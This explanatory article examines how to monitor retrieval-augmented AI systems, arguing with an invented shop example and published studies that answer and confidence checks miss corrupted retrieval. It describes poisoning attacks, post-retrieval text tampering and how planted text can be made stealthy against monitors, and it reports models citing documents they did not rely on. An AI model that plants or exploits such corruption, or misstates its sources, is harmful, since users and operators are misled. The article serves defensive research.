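# Monitoring retrieval-augmented systems: whether answer and confidence checks are enough, and what else to log

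## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and how its retrieval goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and passes that text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that RAG is used because a model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends, so it doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. With RAG, the operator can update the documents without retraining the model.

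The answer depends on the retrieved documents. If they are false, out of date or off topic, or if the one that matters is missing, the model can write a wrong answer that reads as well as a right one. Operators therefore attach monitors to such systems, which are programs that read some of the data from each request and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The simplest monitor reads only the finished answer and a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. The steps between the question and the answer determine whether that is enough or the monitor also needs records of those steps.

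### One request

In this invented example, a customer of an online electronics shop asks the shop's support assistant how long she has to return a laptop. The shop's actual policy allows 30 days.

Before she asked, an indexing program had extracted the text from the shop's web pages and manuals and cut it into passages, or "chunks", of perhaps a few hundred tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write text. Cutting text into chunks of a fixed number of tokens is fast and predictable, as Tang and colleagues note, but a chunk may end in the middle of a thought.

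An embedding model then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar vectors. The program stored each vector with its passage and some facts about the passage's origin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these facts as the source address, page number, section title and timestamp. Systems often keep a keyword index as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using both, because keyword search finds exact matches such as product numbers and vector search finds paraphrases.

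When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares this vector with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, a test of a small RAG system, uses too. It is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

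Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th number in the question's vector and $d_i$ the $i$-th number in the passage's. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. This is the retrieval score, and the retriever returns the passages with the highest scores. Fasolino's system returns three. The shop's returns five:

| Passage | Content | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| C | Laptop returns within 90 days (wrong) | 0.86 |
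| A | Laptop returns within 30 days | 0.84 |
| B | Laptop returns within 30 days | 0.81 |
| D | Off topic | 0.62 |
| E | Off topic | 0.58 |

Passage C ranks first because its vector is closest to the question's. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true. A passage with the wrong number of days is still about laptop returns, and it can easily score higher than the correct one if its wording is closer to the customer's.

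Many systems add a reranker at this point, a second model that reorders the candidates. Tang and colleagues explain that the retriever is meant to find every useful passage (recall), and the reranker to keep out the rest (precision). Some systems then prune the passages or replace them with summaries. The shop's system does none of this, so the passages stay in the order shown in the table.

Next the system builds the prompt, the full text that the language model receives. By default it combines the passages with the question and some instructions. Fasolino's instructions, for example, are to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The generator, the model that writes the answer, then produces "90 days" with a citation to passage C, and the system reports a confidence of 0.97.

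The prompt contained the right figure twice and the wrong figure once, and the generator wrote the wrong one. No step in this process counts how many passages support each figure. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), a benchmark for RAG systems with damaged document collections, describes the generator as resolving conflicts between the retrieved text and what it learned in training, using a rule that it also learned in training and that no one wrote down. The paper offers this as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism.

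The shop's system runs each step once, in a fixed order. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so one request can involve several searches, each with its own passages and scores. A bad passage can then misdirect the next search before the model writes its answer.

### What the generator computes

The generator writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which the customer never sees. The probability assigned to the token it then writes is called that token's token probability. In the laptop request, when the generator was about to write the number, it assigned most of the probability to "90" and perhaps a little to "30". All these probabilities are conditional on the prompt, including passage C.

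To compute the next token's probabilities, the model draws on the earlier tokens in unequal shares. An attention weight is the share it gives to one input token while producing another. The weights in each set add up to 1, and the model computes many sets for each token because it has a stack of layers, each with several attention units, or heads, working in parallel. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. Each layer revises the vector from the layer below, and the model computes the probabilities from the top layer's vector.

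Reading attention weights and hidden states requires white-box access, which an operator has when it runs the model on its own machines. Commercial interfaces usually return only the answer text, sometimes with token probabilities.

### What can be wrong with the retrieved text

From here on, "corrupted retrieval" means a retrieved set that is false, outdated, irrelevant, tampered with or missing the needed document, whatever the cause.

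A retrieved document can be false, or it can be outdated, meaning that it was correct when written. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, by Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), experts labelling search results found a false page that gave May 30, 2017 as the release date of a television season. The season had begun on April 4 and ended on May 30. The researchers also searched for the number of countries that have recognised same-sex marriage, and got pages with 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. The difference matters for monitoring because a timestamp can expose an outdated page but not a false one published recently.

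A system can notice a contradiction only if it retrieves both conflicting passages, so one that had retrieved passage C without passage A would have found none. Sources can also disagree without any of them being wrong. A search for what "CI" means in police work returns both "Confidential Informant" and "Circle Inspector", and both are correct. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries, and experts found some difference between sources in 297 of them. The experts traced only 62 of those to outdated information and 5 to misinformation. The other 230 were questions with several compatible answers or topics on which sources present opposing views. These figures can't be used as rates for ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked queries that were likely to produce conflicts. They also searched the web through Google, which ranks bad pages lower, while a shop's document folder has no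 such filter.

Alerting on every disagreement between sources would therefore produce mostly false alarms, at least on queries like these. It is also hard to identify why sources disagree. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked a range of current models to identify the type of conflict for 406 of the same queries. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right on 70.0% of them, and no model did well on the four cases of misinformation in the test.

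Irrelevant passages share words with the question but are about something else. LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, written for users of the company's software for building RAG systems, lists this failure first and warns that such passages can have high similarity scores. In the laptop request, passages D and E do no visible harm because other passages answer the question. If all five passages were like these, the generator would have nothing to answer from but might still write a plausible answer.

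When none of the retrieved passages answers the question, a document is usually missing. The retriever returns its five best candidates whether or not any of them is good, so the next-best passage takes the missing document's place, though a monitor might detect the absence from retrieval scores. The needed text may never have been in the collection, or the system may have lost it during indexing. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an indexing program that discards every chunk of fewer than 20 tokens, which would remove a line such as "Laptops: 30 days" if it stood alone in its chunk. The paper records whether the correct answer survives this step at each chunk size.

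Finally, text can change after retrieval. Fasolino studies an attacker who rewrites passages between the retriever and the prompt, through a compromised cache or serving layer, a document store edited in place, or a rendering step that alters the text. His test edits swap a name or a number or insert a negation, so that "over 13,000 miles" becomes "over 3,000 miles". A summariser that drops a "not" by accident would have the same effect. The error exists only in the prompt, so everything upstream looks healthy. The retriever's score is correct for the original passage, and the index may still hold the right sentence.

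A system can also retrieve good passages and still get the answer wrong because the generator ignores them. This is a generation failure rather than corrupted retrieval, though the two can look identical from the outside.

### Accident and poisoning

Most of these defects can occur without an attacker. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark around four kinds of corruption, each representing an everyday problem. Confident false answers represent values that someone mistyped or didn't update after a policy change. Wrong digits represent scanning and data-entry errors. Off-topic filler represents the clutter that builds up when people add documents and never remove any, and contradictory statements represent conflicts in collections that draw on several sources. The false answers and contradictions reduced the tested models' accuracy far more than the filler did.

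LlamaIndex adds causes that come from how the index is built and updated. An index may contain both old and new versions of a document, or a new release may go live before its index is fully built. An engineer may also change the embedding model and forget to rebuild the index. The system then compares question vectors from one model with passage vectors from another, and queries that used to work return irrelevant results.

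Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of retrieval by planting a document for the system to retrieve and treat as true. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it among attacks on the integrity of AI systems. The attacker manipulates the document collection to get a chosen output for particular questions. This requires no access to the model, and on the open web, publishing a page can be enough. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, describes a harmless case in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. He says Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact within 24 hours.

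A Business Insider reporter then tried and failed to take the title from him with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain guesses that other pages were repeating his version by then, including his own BBC story, which said the claim was untrue. Two anecdotes are not enough to estimate a success rate, but they do show that an attack must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank the planted document high enough to enter the prompt, and the generator must rely on it over whatever else is there. Germain had chosen a subject nobody else had written about, so the generator had little other material to use. In the laptop request, passage C meets both conditions against two competing passages.

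Passage C may be left over from an old holiday offer, a scanner may have misread a digit, or a fraudster with access to the shop's help forum may have written it. The sentence is the same in each case, so a monitor that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish these causes, though the source and timestamp might help. The cause matters even if the monitor's only task is to stop the wrong answer, because an attacker who knows what the monitor measures can write the planted text to pass, while accidental errors are not designed to avoid detection. Good results against accidental errors are therefore weak evidence about how well the monitor handles attacks.

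### Where a monitor can read

Each step of the request leaves something that a program could record.

| Step | What a monitor can read | In the laptop request |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Source, timestamp, index version, embedding model | Where passage C came from, and when |
| Search | Query as sent, passages returned, retrieval scores | C 0.86, A 0.84, B 0.81, D 0.62, E 0.58 |
| Reranking and pruning | New order and scores; text before and after | Nothing, since the shop skips this step |
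| Prompt | The exact text that the generator receives | Five passages, with C first |
| Generation | Token probabilities; with white-box access, attention weights and hidden states | The probabilities of "90" and "30"; the attention on passage C |
| Output | Answer, citations, confidence score | "90 days", citing C, 0.97 |

Everything in the rows between the question and the output is an intermediate signal. The contribution of a single document is another intermediate signal, but no step produces it as a by-product. To measure it directly, the system has to run the generator again, for example without passage C, and compare the results.

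The operator of the search software can record the first four rows of the table whichever model writes the answer. LlamaIndex asks its users to keep at least the query, the retrieved passages, their scores, an identifier for the index and the final prompt for every failed answer, and suggests checking the passages first. If they lack the answer, retrieval failed; otherwise the fault is in a later step. The output row alone can't show which of these happened. Tang and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation that scores only the final answer confuses evidence the retriever never found with evidence the generator ignored. A monitor limited to the output row has only the customer's question, the words "90 days", a citation to a real passage containing those words, and the number 0.97.

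## What it would take for output checks to be sufficient

An output-level check uses only the question, the answer and the confidence attached to the answer. Whether such checks are enough depends on whether the operator needs to detect wrong answers, detect corrupted retrieval, find the document at fault, or explain the failure to a person. A check that works for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

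### Four jobs

In the laptop request, noticing the wrong answer means flagging "90 days", noticing corrupted retrieval means flagging the set of five passages, and finding the document at fault means naming passage C. An explanation would add, for example, that passage C describes an expired holiday offer and ranked above the current policy.

An answer can be right even when retrieval is corrupted. The generator could have written "30 days" with passage C in its prompt. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that extract data from datasheets, uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes the output check but reached its answer through a defective process. Answers also go wrong when retrieval works. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of several RAG systems, found that in a third of one vendor's failures in a pilot run, the system declined to answer or answered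 incorrectly even though the retrieved text contained the correct answer. Searching the index for bad documents would not explain those failures.

Finding the document at fault requires connecting the wrong answer to the passages the retriever returned. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) distinguishes a failure, one query's visible misbehaviour, from a fault, the underlying cause that may produce many failures. It groups failures whose retrieved passages overlap strongly and treats each group as one fault, which a developer can then repair, for instance by re-indexing. An output check can identify the failures, but grouping them this way also requires the retrieved passages.

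Citations in the answer help less than they seem to. The laptop answer cites passage C, which did cause the error, but a model can also cite a document that it did not rely on. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. Jain and Vedam reran questions with one document removed, replaced or duplicated, and found that a run could change a good deal while its answer scores stayed the same. Running this test requires control of retrieval.

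Explaining why an answer is wrong requires the most data. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing RAG systems, assigns each wrong answer one main cause through a fixed sequence of checks. It checks the answer first, then whether the search found enough of the evidence, then whether that evidence reached the prompt. It attributes the error to the generator only if all the earlier checks pass. The procedure uses the retrieved text and a reference answer, but a reference answer is usually unavailable for live traffic.

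### The argument against sufficiency

The case against relying on outputs alone has two premises.

1. The monitor computes its verdict from the question, the answer and the confidence, and from nothing else.
2. Some corrupted runs have the same question, answer and confidence as some clean runs.
3. Therefore the monitor gives both kinds of run the same verdict, and one of the verdicts is wrong.

The conclusion follows because a function always returns the same value for the same input. Adding randomness doesn't help, since the monitor would then raise an alarm with the same probability on both runs.

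Suppose the shop did allow 90 days over the holidays. A customer who asked in December got "90 days" with a confidence of 0.97, which was correct. The offer then ended, but nobody removed the page. A customer who asks in February gets the same answer with the same confidence, but the answer is now false.

A monitor with access to the current policy would flag the February answer. But this takes a separate source for the correct answer, and an operator who had one for every question would have little use for retrieval. More realistically, a monitor would have partial information, such as a rule that rejects any return period above 60 days. That rule would catch this error but miss a false "45 days". Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on what information the monitor already has. If it has no information on whether the shop allows 30 days or 90, it can't distinguish the February answer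 from the December one.

The premise is easier to satisfy when the goal is to notice corrupted retrieval, because the facts don't have to change. If the system retrieves passage C but the generator doesn't use it and writes "30 days", the output can be the same as in a run that never retrieved passage C.

The argument also has a graded form. Call the share of corrupted runs that trigger an alarm the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of clean runs that trigger one the false positive rate (FPR). Let $P$ be the distribution of question, answer and confidence over clean runs, and $Q$ the same distribution over corrupted runs. A monitor amounts to a set $S$ of combinations on which it raises an alarm, so

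$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = Q(S) - P(S) \le \max_{S'}\,[\,Q(S') - P(S')\,].$$

The right-hand side is 1 if clean and corrupted runs never share a combination. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case no monitor can flag corrupted runs more often than clean ones. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, similarly define the stealth of a poisoning attack through a game in which a defender receives a clean and a corrupted retrieved set in random order and must pick the corrupted one. The defender's advantage is the distance between the probability of winning and one half, and a perfectly stealthy attack reduces it to zero. A version for output checks would give the defender the two outputs instead of the two retrieved sets.

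Logic settles only that matching runs are fatal to an output check. How many corrupted runs match clean ones is an empirical matter.

### How often a wrong answer looks like a right one

Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, measured something close to this for one confidence score, the agreement between repeated answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered each question five times on six question-answering test sets. All five attempts agreed on 59% of the 280 wrong answers with ordinary vector search, and on 42% of the 339 wrong answers with a system that searches a graph of entities and their relations.

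One of his examples asks which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt, honours. The correct answer is Seti I. The retriever fixed on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five. The probability of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ depends on the retrieved context $c$:

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_c p(r \mid q, c)\,p(c \mid q)$$

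If the retriever returns the same context $c^\star$ every time, the sum reduces to $p(r \mid q, c^\star)$. Drawing more samples then measures only how much the generator's answers vary given that context, not whether the context is any good. When Julka raised the number of samples to 20 on one of the test sets, 68% of the wrong answers from vector search were still unanimous.

A unanimous wrong answer gets the same agreement score as a unanimous right one. On these tests, a monitor that flags only disagreement could catch at most 41% of the errors from vector search. The share of errors that were unanimous varied widely by subject, from 9% of 11 errors on a set of clinical questions to 84% of 25 errors on a set of yes/no questions about biomedical abstracts. Not every unanimous error is a retrieval failure, because a model can be consistently wrong from its training alone, so Julka treats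 his percentages as an upper limit. Agreement is also only one kind of confidence, although Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Bites* that poisoned answers were more confident than clean ones by token probability as well. Enough errors were unanimous here to refute any general claim that agreement is sufficient, but an operator would have to measure the share again on her own questions and model.

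### The case for watching only the output

Even if all of this is true, there is still a good case for output checks. Customers act on the answer and never see the retrieval scores. If a bad passage leaves the answer unchanged, it won't cause anyone to return a laptop too late, so an alarm about it takes an engineer's time without protecting any customer.

Some of the evidence fits this view. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, documents with wrong digits still gave the correct option, and they did far less harm than documents that gave a false one. Where corrupted documents did serious damage, the damage was plain in the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without documents, 98.6% with clean documents and 27% with falsified ones.

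Output checks also work with any generator, including one behind a commercial interface, and still work after a change of supplier. Julka found that when retrieval ran in its normal mode, scores computed from the answers ranked errors more consistently than his checks on the evidence or the graph. The score he favours needs only the text of the question and the answers.

The weak point is the assumption that harm which comes through the output is also recognisable there. Yang and colleagues could see accuracy fall to 27% because they had an answer key, which the monitor lacks. The answer "90 days" can harm a customer precisely because nothing about it looks wrong.

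Corruption that does no harm at first may also cause harm later. If the generator ignores passage C today, the passage remains in the index. Tomorrow a customer may phrase the question so that the retriever returns passage C without A and B, and the generator then has only the wrong figure to work from. Attackers can aim for this. Yang and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which planted passages transferred across queries. An alarm on the first request, when the answer was still right, would have given the shop time to remove the page. The value of that warning depends on how many later questions retrieve the same document, and is close to zero if only one unusual question ever does.

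Ren and colleagues' detector also flags poisoning that failed to change the answer. An operator who wants to find corrupted retrieval would count these alarms as correct, while one who only wants to stop wrong answers would count them as false.

Output checks are portable, which is a real advantage over monitors that use attention weights or hidden states. The advantage is much smaller over a record of the retrieved passages, which doesn't depend on the generator either. Output checks could be sufficient if the operator only needs to stop wrong answers, questions seldom share documents, and wrong answers seldom look like right ones. The shop may meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the other two.

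### The same argument against intermediate signals

The two-premise argument also applies to monitors that check more than outputs. Even if a monitor receives the entire trace, including every passage, score, attention weight and hidden state, the conclusion still holds for any corrupted run whose trace matches that of a clean run.

Suppose three retrieved passages give 90 days and two give 30. The shop may allow 90 days and have two outdated pages, or it may allow 30 and have three wrong ones. The passages, the retrieval scores and everything inside the model are the same in both cases, because the system computes the scores and the model's internal values from the text, not from the shop's actual policy. Choudhary and colleagues call robustness against a corrupted majority "information-theoretically impossible without external ground truth", so their attention-based filter assumes that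 the bad passages are a minority. They add that an even split between one correct document and one false one is just as undecidable.

Checks on the process can miss the same kind of error. Julka's graph check tests whether the answer is reachable from the entities in the question, so a wrong but coherent part of the graph passes. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* describes rules that test whether an agent used its tools. They caught every planted failure with two of the models tested (32 of 32 and 21 of 21), but the researchers acknowledge that they planted those failures by withholding exactly the tools the rules check for. An agent that used its tools on the wrong document would pass.

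Reading the full trace still helps, because fewer clean runs will match a corrupted one on everything it records. A monitor that reads the trace can do at least as well as one that reads only the output, since it can ignore the rest. In the laptop request, the trace shows a disagreement between passages that doesn't appear in the output. This disagreement justifies a closer look but doesn't prove the answer wrong, because the same passages disagreed in the same way in December, when passage C was right. To tell the two months apart, the monitor needs only a little outside information, such as an expiry date on the offer or a rule that the official policy page overrides other pages. Even without that information, a monitor that reads the trace can show both figures and their sources to an employee who knows the policy.

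### Precision when corruption is rare

A monitor that separates clean from corrupted runs fairly well can still be unusable. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. The threshold fixes the TPR and the FPR. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it also depends on how common corruption is. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is corrupted, then, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it,

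$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Take 100,000 requests, of which 100 are corrupted, and a monitor that detects 90% of corrupted requests and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. It produces 90 true alarms. It also produces 4,995 false ones, which is 5% of the 99,900 clean requests. The precision is 90 out of 5,085, or about 1.8%. The same monitor looks very different where corruption is more common:

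| Corrupted requests per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 26.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The rate in the middle row is plausible when the goal is to notice wrong answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, wrong answers with retrieved sources attached made up about 2% of answers for every RAG system tested. Nobody has a comparable figure for poisoning in ordinary traffic, so the rate in the bottom row is an assumption.

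With 100 corrupted requests, raising detection from 90% to 95% adds five true alarms, while halving the false positive rate removes about 2,500 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that if the share were lower, the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

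Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers an automatic step that takes little compute, such as a second search. If each alarm goes to a person, the shop's staff would read about 56 cases to find one corrupted request.

### What balanced benchmarks hide

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the comparison always takes one case of each kind, AUROC doesn't change when corruption becomes rare. At the rates in the example, a monitor that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" has an AUROC of 0.925 in every row of the table.

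Many benchmarks, including the one used by Ren and colleagues, contain equal numbers of clean and corrupted cases. The example monitor's precision on such a benchmark is 94.7%, but that figure is almost useless for estimating its precision in the shop. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show how the mix of cases affects precision, using 20 cases. When they change the mix from 10 positive and 10 negative cases to 5 positive and 15 negative, precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, while TPR, FPR and accuracy stay the same.

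Abbasi and colleagues measured the gap on detectors that read AI agents' tool calls, a different task to which the same arithmetic applies. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

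A balanced test is useful because it measures TPR and FPR efficiently, and anyone can then put a realistic $\pi$ into the formula. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misconduct by language models, does this with an assumed rate of 8%. To meet its criteria, a monitor must miss at most 25% of bad cases, and at least 70% of its alarms must be correct. No model tested met both conditions.

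The recalculation requires the false positive rate at the threshold the operator will use, which published evaluations often omit. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 didn't report it. AUROC is no substitute, because it measures only the order of the scores. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as clean ones. Their own detector had missed none of the poisoned documents before padding. At the same threshold, it missed 98.6% of the padded ones, although its AUROC was still 0.953. The poisoned documents mostly still scored above the clean ones, but nearly all had dropped below the threshold. With a new threshold set to allow 5% false positives, the detector missed 32.1%.

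When corruption is rare, a monitor needs a very low false positive rate, which small tests can't establish. Eleven of the 21 evaluations used 100 target questions per dataset. A monitor with a 3% false positive rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 100 clean requests, but it would raise about 3,000 on the shop's traffic.

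## Checks on the final answer

An operator can compare a finished answer with a reference answer, use a second model to judge it, check whether the retrieved documents support each of its claims, or check its citations. The comparison needs a verified reference answer, which live questions rarely have. Checking claims and citations requires the retrieved text, so an operator who does either already logs more than the output.

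### How each check works

The simplest way to check an answer is to match strings. Yang and colleagues ask multiple-choice questions, so their program takes the first letter from A to D in the response and compares it with the answer key. Free-text answers are harder to check. Fasolino at first searched each answer for a keyword from the correct one, but this search would match a wrong answer that placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, not Paris". His revised program first separates out refusals, then ignores negated keywords.

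*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy, also takes into account what the model can answer without documents. If the model can answer a question correctly without them, it should still do so whatever the retriever returns. Otherwise, it should answer correctly when a document contains the answer and say that it can't when none does. Generators of every size did worst on this standard when the researchers altered the documents. Operators can run such tests before a launch or an update.

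A judge model rates an answer to a question without needing a reference answer. Without documents, it can compare the answer only with what it learned in training, which doesn't help it check whether the shop's holiday offer has ended. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites tests in which judge models scored below 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence.

The groundedness check, which evaluation software often calls faithfulness, gives the judge the retrieved documents too. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, describes the procedure. A language model lists the claims in the answer, then decides for each one whether it follows from the retrieved text. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the score as

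$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}.$$

*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, calls this the "primary quantitative safeguard against hallucination" in RAG systems.

The result depends on how the score is defined. DeepEval, one of the tools that compute such a score, penalizes claims that contradict the documents but not claims that merely lack support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used this tool and reported scores of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems with retrieval and 0.978 for a model that received no documents, because nothing can contradict an empty context. The score also ignores omissions, which rewards a model for saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compared answers with a complete list of the relevant facts, and counting missing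 facts too changed the ranking of the models.

For citations, *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with references, uses two measures. Suppose claim $c_i$ cites the set of documents $R_i$. An entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another, sets $f(c_i, R_i)$ to 1 if those documents together support the claim and to 0 if they don't. Citation recall is the share of the $N$ claims that have this support:

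$$C_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(c_i, R_i)$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. A citation counts if its claim is supported and the cited document either supports the claim alone or is needed for the other cited documents to support it.

### The laptop answer under these checks

The answer "90 days" makes one claim and cites passage C, which gives exactly that period. Its faithfulness is 1 out of 1, and so are its citation recall and precision. If the generator had cited the off-topic passage D as well, precision would have dropped to one half, though the answer would have been just as wrong. Other answers to the same question show what the checks respond to:

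| Answer | Comparison with the 30-day policy | Claim and citation checks |
|---|---|---|
| "90 days", citing C | Wrong | Pass |
| "30 days", citing A | Right | Pass |
| "60 days", citing A | Wrong | Fail |
| "30 days", citing D, with only D and E in the prompt | Right | Fail |

The checks measure whether the answer agrees with the documents, so they catch the invented "60 days", raise a false alarm when the model answers correctly from memory, and miss the error that comes from passage C.

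*RAG-Stress* (2026), a different study from the RAGSTRESS benchmark, tests this kind of error directly. It took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents and added text edited to support a particular false answer. Compared with softer instructions, strict instructions to trust the documents raised the share of answers that switched to the false one by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points on two sets of questions. Operators add such instructions to stop models from inventing things, but in these tests the instructions increased the errors that a groundedness check can't detect.

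A stricter checker could also search for retrieved passages that contradict the claim. It would find A and B and flag the laptop answer, but it would have flagged the correct answer in December too. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a software package for evaluating language models, notes that a grounded answer can rest on a stale or misattributed source. One of the package's checks tests whether each document was current on the day of the decision. The checks can also return "unknown", which is more accurate than a pass when the shop has recorded no end date for the offer.

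*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) studies a further problem with long answers, in agents that search the web and write cited reports. A report can mislead even when every citation supports its sentence, because the agent read a one-sided selection of the available documents. The paper's proposed correction uses logged probabilities of selecting each document, which the finished report doesn't contain.

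### Accuracy when the documents are corrupted

Yang and colleagues measured how much each type of corruption reduces models' accuracy. They ran five models on 700 questions in each of 15 conditions: no documents, clean documents, a mixture of everything, and four types of corruption at three levels of severity. With clean documents, all five models answered between 98.6% and 100% of questions correctly. The table shows the drop from clean-document accuracy in percentage points, averaged over severity.

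| Corruption | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 25.0 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Contradiction | 10.5 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Wrong digits | 3.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Off-topic filler | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Mixture | 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 18.4 | 23.9 |

The small losses from filler show only that models can skip irrelevant sentences. The documents with added filler still gave the right answer, so this condition doesn't represent a missing document. In the mixture, about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupted, yet losses were far smaller than with false answers alone, presumably because a correct document was often also retrieved.

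The severity of the false answers made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.4% with subtle ones and 52.4% with obvious ones. Contradictions lowered its score most at the middle severity level, where it scored 41.1%, compared with about 56% at the other two. A language model assigned the severity labels and no person checked them, so a case labeled "obvious" may not be obvious to a reader.

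An operator also can't infer how well a model resists false documents from how much it knows. Without documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 78.6%. With false documents, Qwen3-32B fell to 29.9% and Opus 4.6 only to 74.7%. Opus 4.6 is the newest of the five models, and later ones, which the benchmark doesn't include, may resist even better. The benchmark's documents are also artificial, because a single model, Claude 3 Haiku, rewrote exam questions as short articles and then corrupted them.

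A monitor without the answer key would have had a letter and a document stating that the letter was correct. In the false-answer condition, a groundedness check would have passed answers that repeated the document's error and flagged answers in which the model overrode it. Opus 4.6 answered about three quarters of these questions correctly, so most of the alarms on its answers would have been false. In the contradiction condition, the document stated both answers, so the check could have found support for either.

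### Fabricating and refusing

The benchmark scores only a letter, so it can't measure how often models would decline to answer if allowed. Fasolino measured this with free-text answers from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose instructions allowed it to decline. He edited up to three passages after retrieval. His editing rules often left passages unchanged, so he grouped the runs by how many passages actually changed.

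| Passages edited | Runs | No longer correct | Repeats the false value | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "no longer correct" column covers only runs where the model had answered correctly from the unedited text. When all three passages were edited, the model declined to answer about four times as often as it repeated a false value. These estimates are rough because the test had only 37 distinct questions. The interval around the 72.0% figure runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

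The model repeated swapped names and numbers in 15.2% of runs but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%. A wrong number of days in a returns policy is therefore the kind of error this model passes on.

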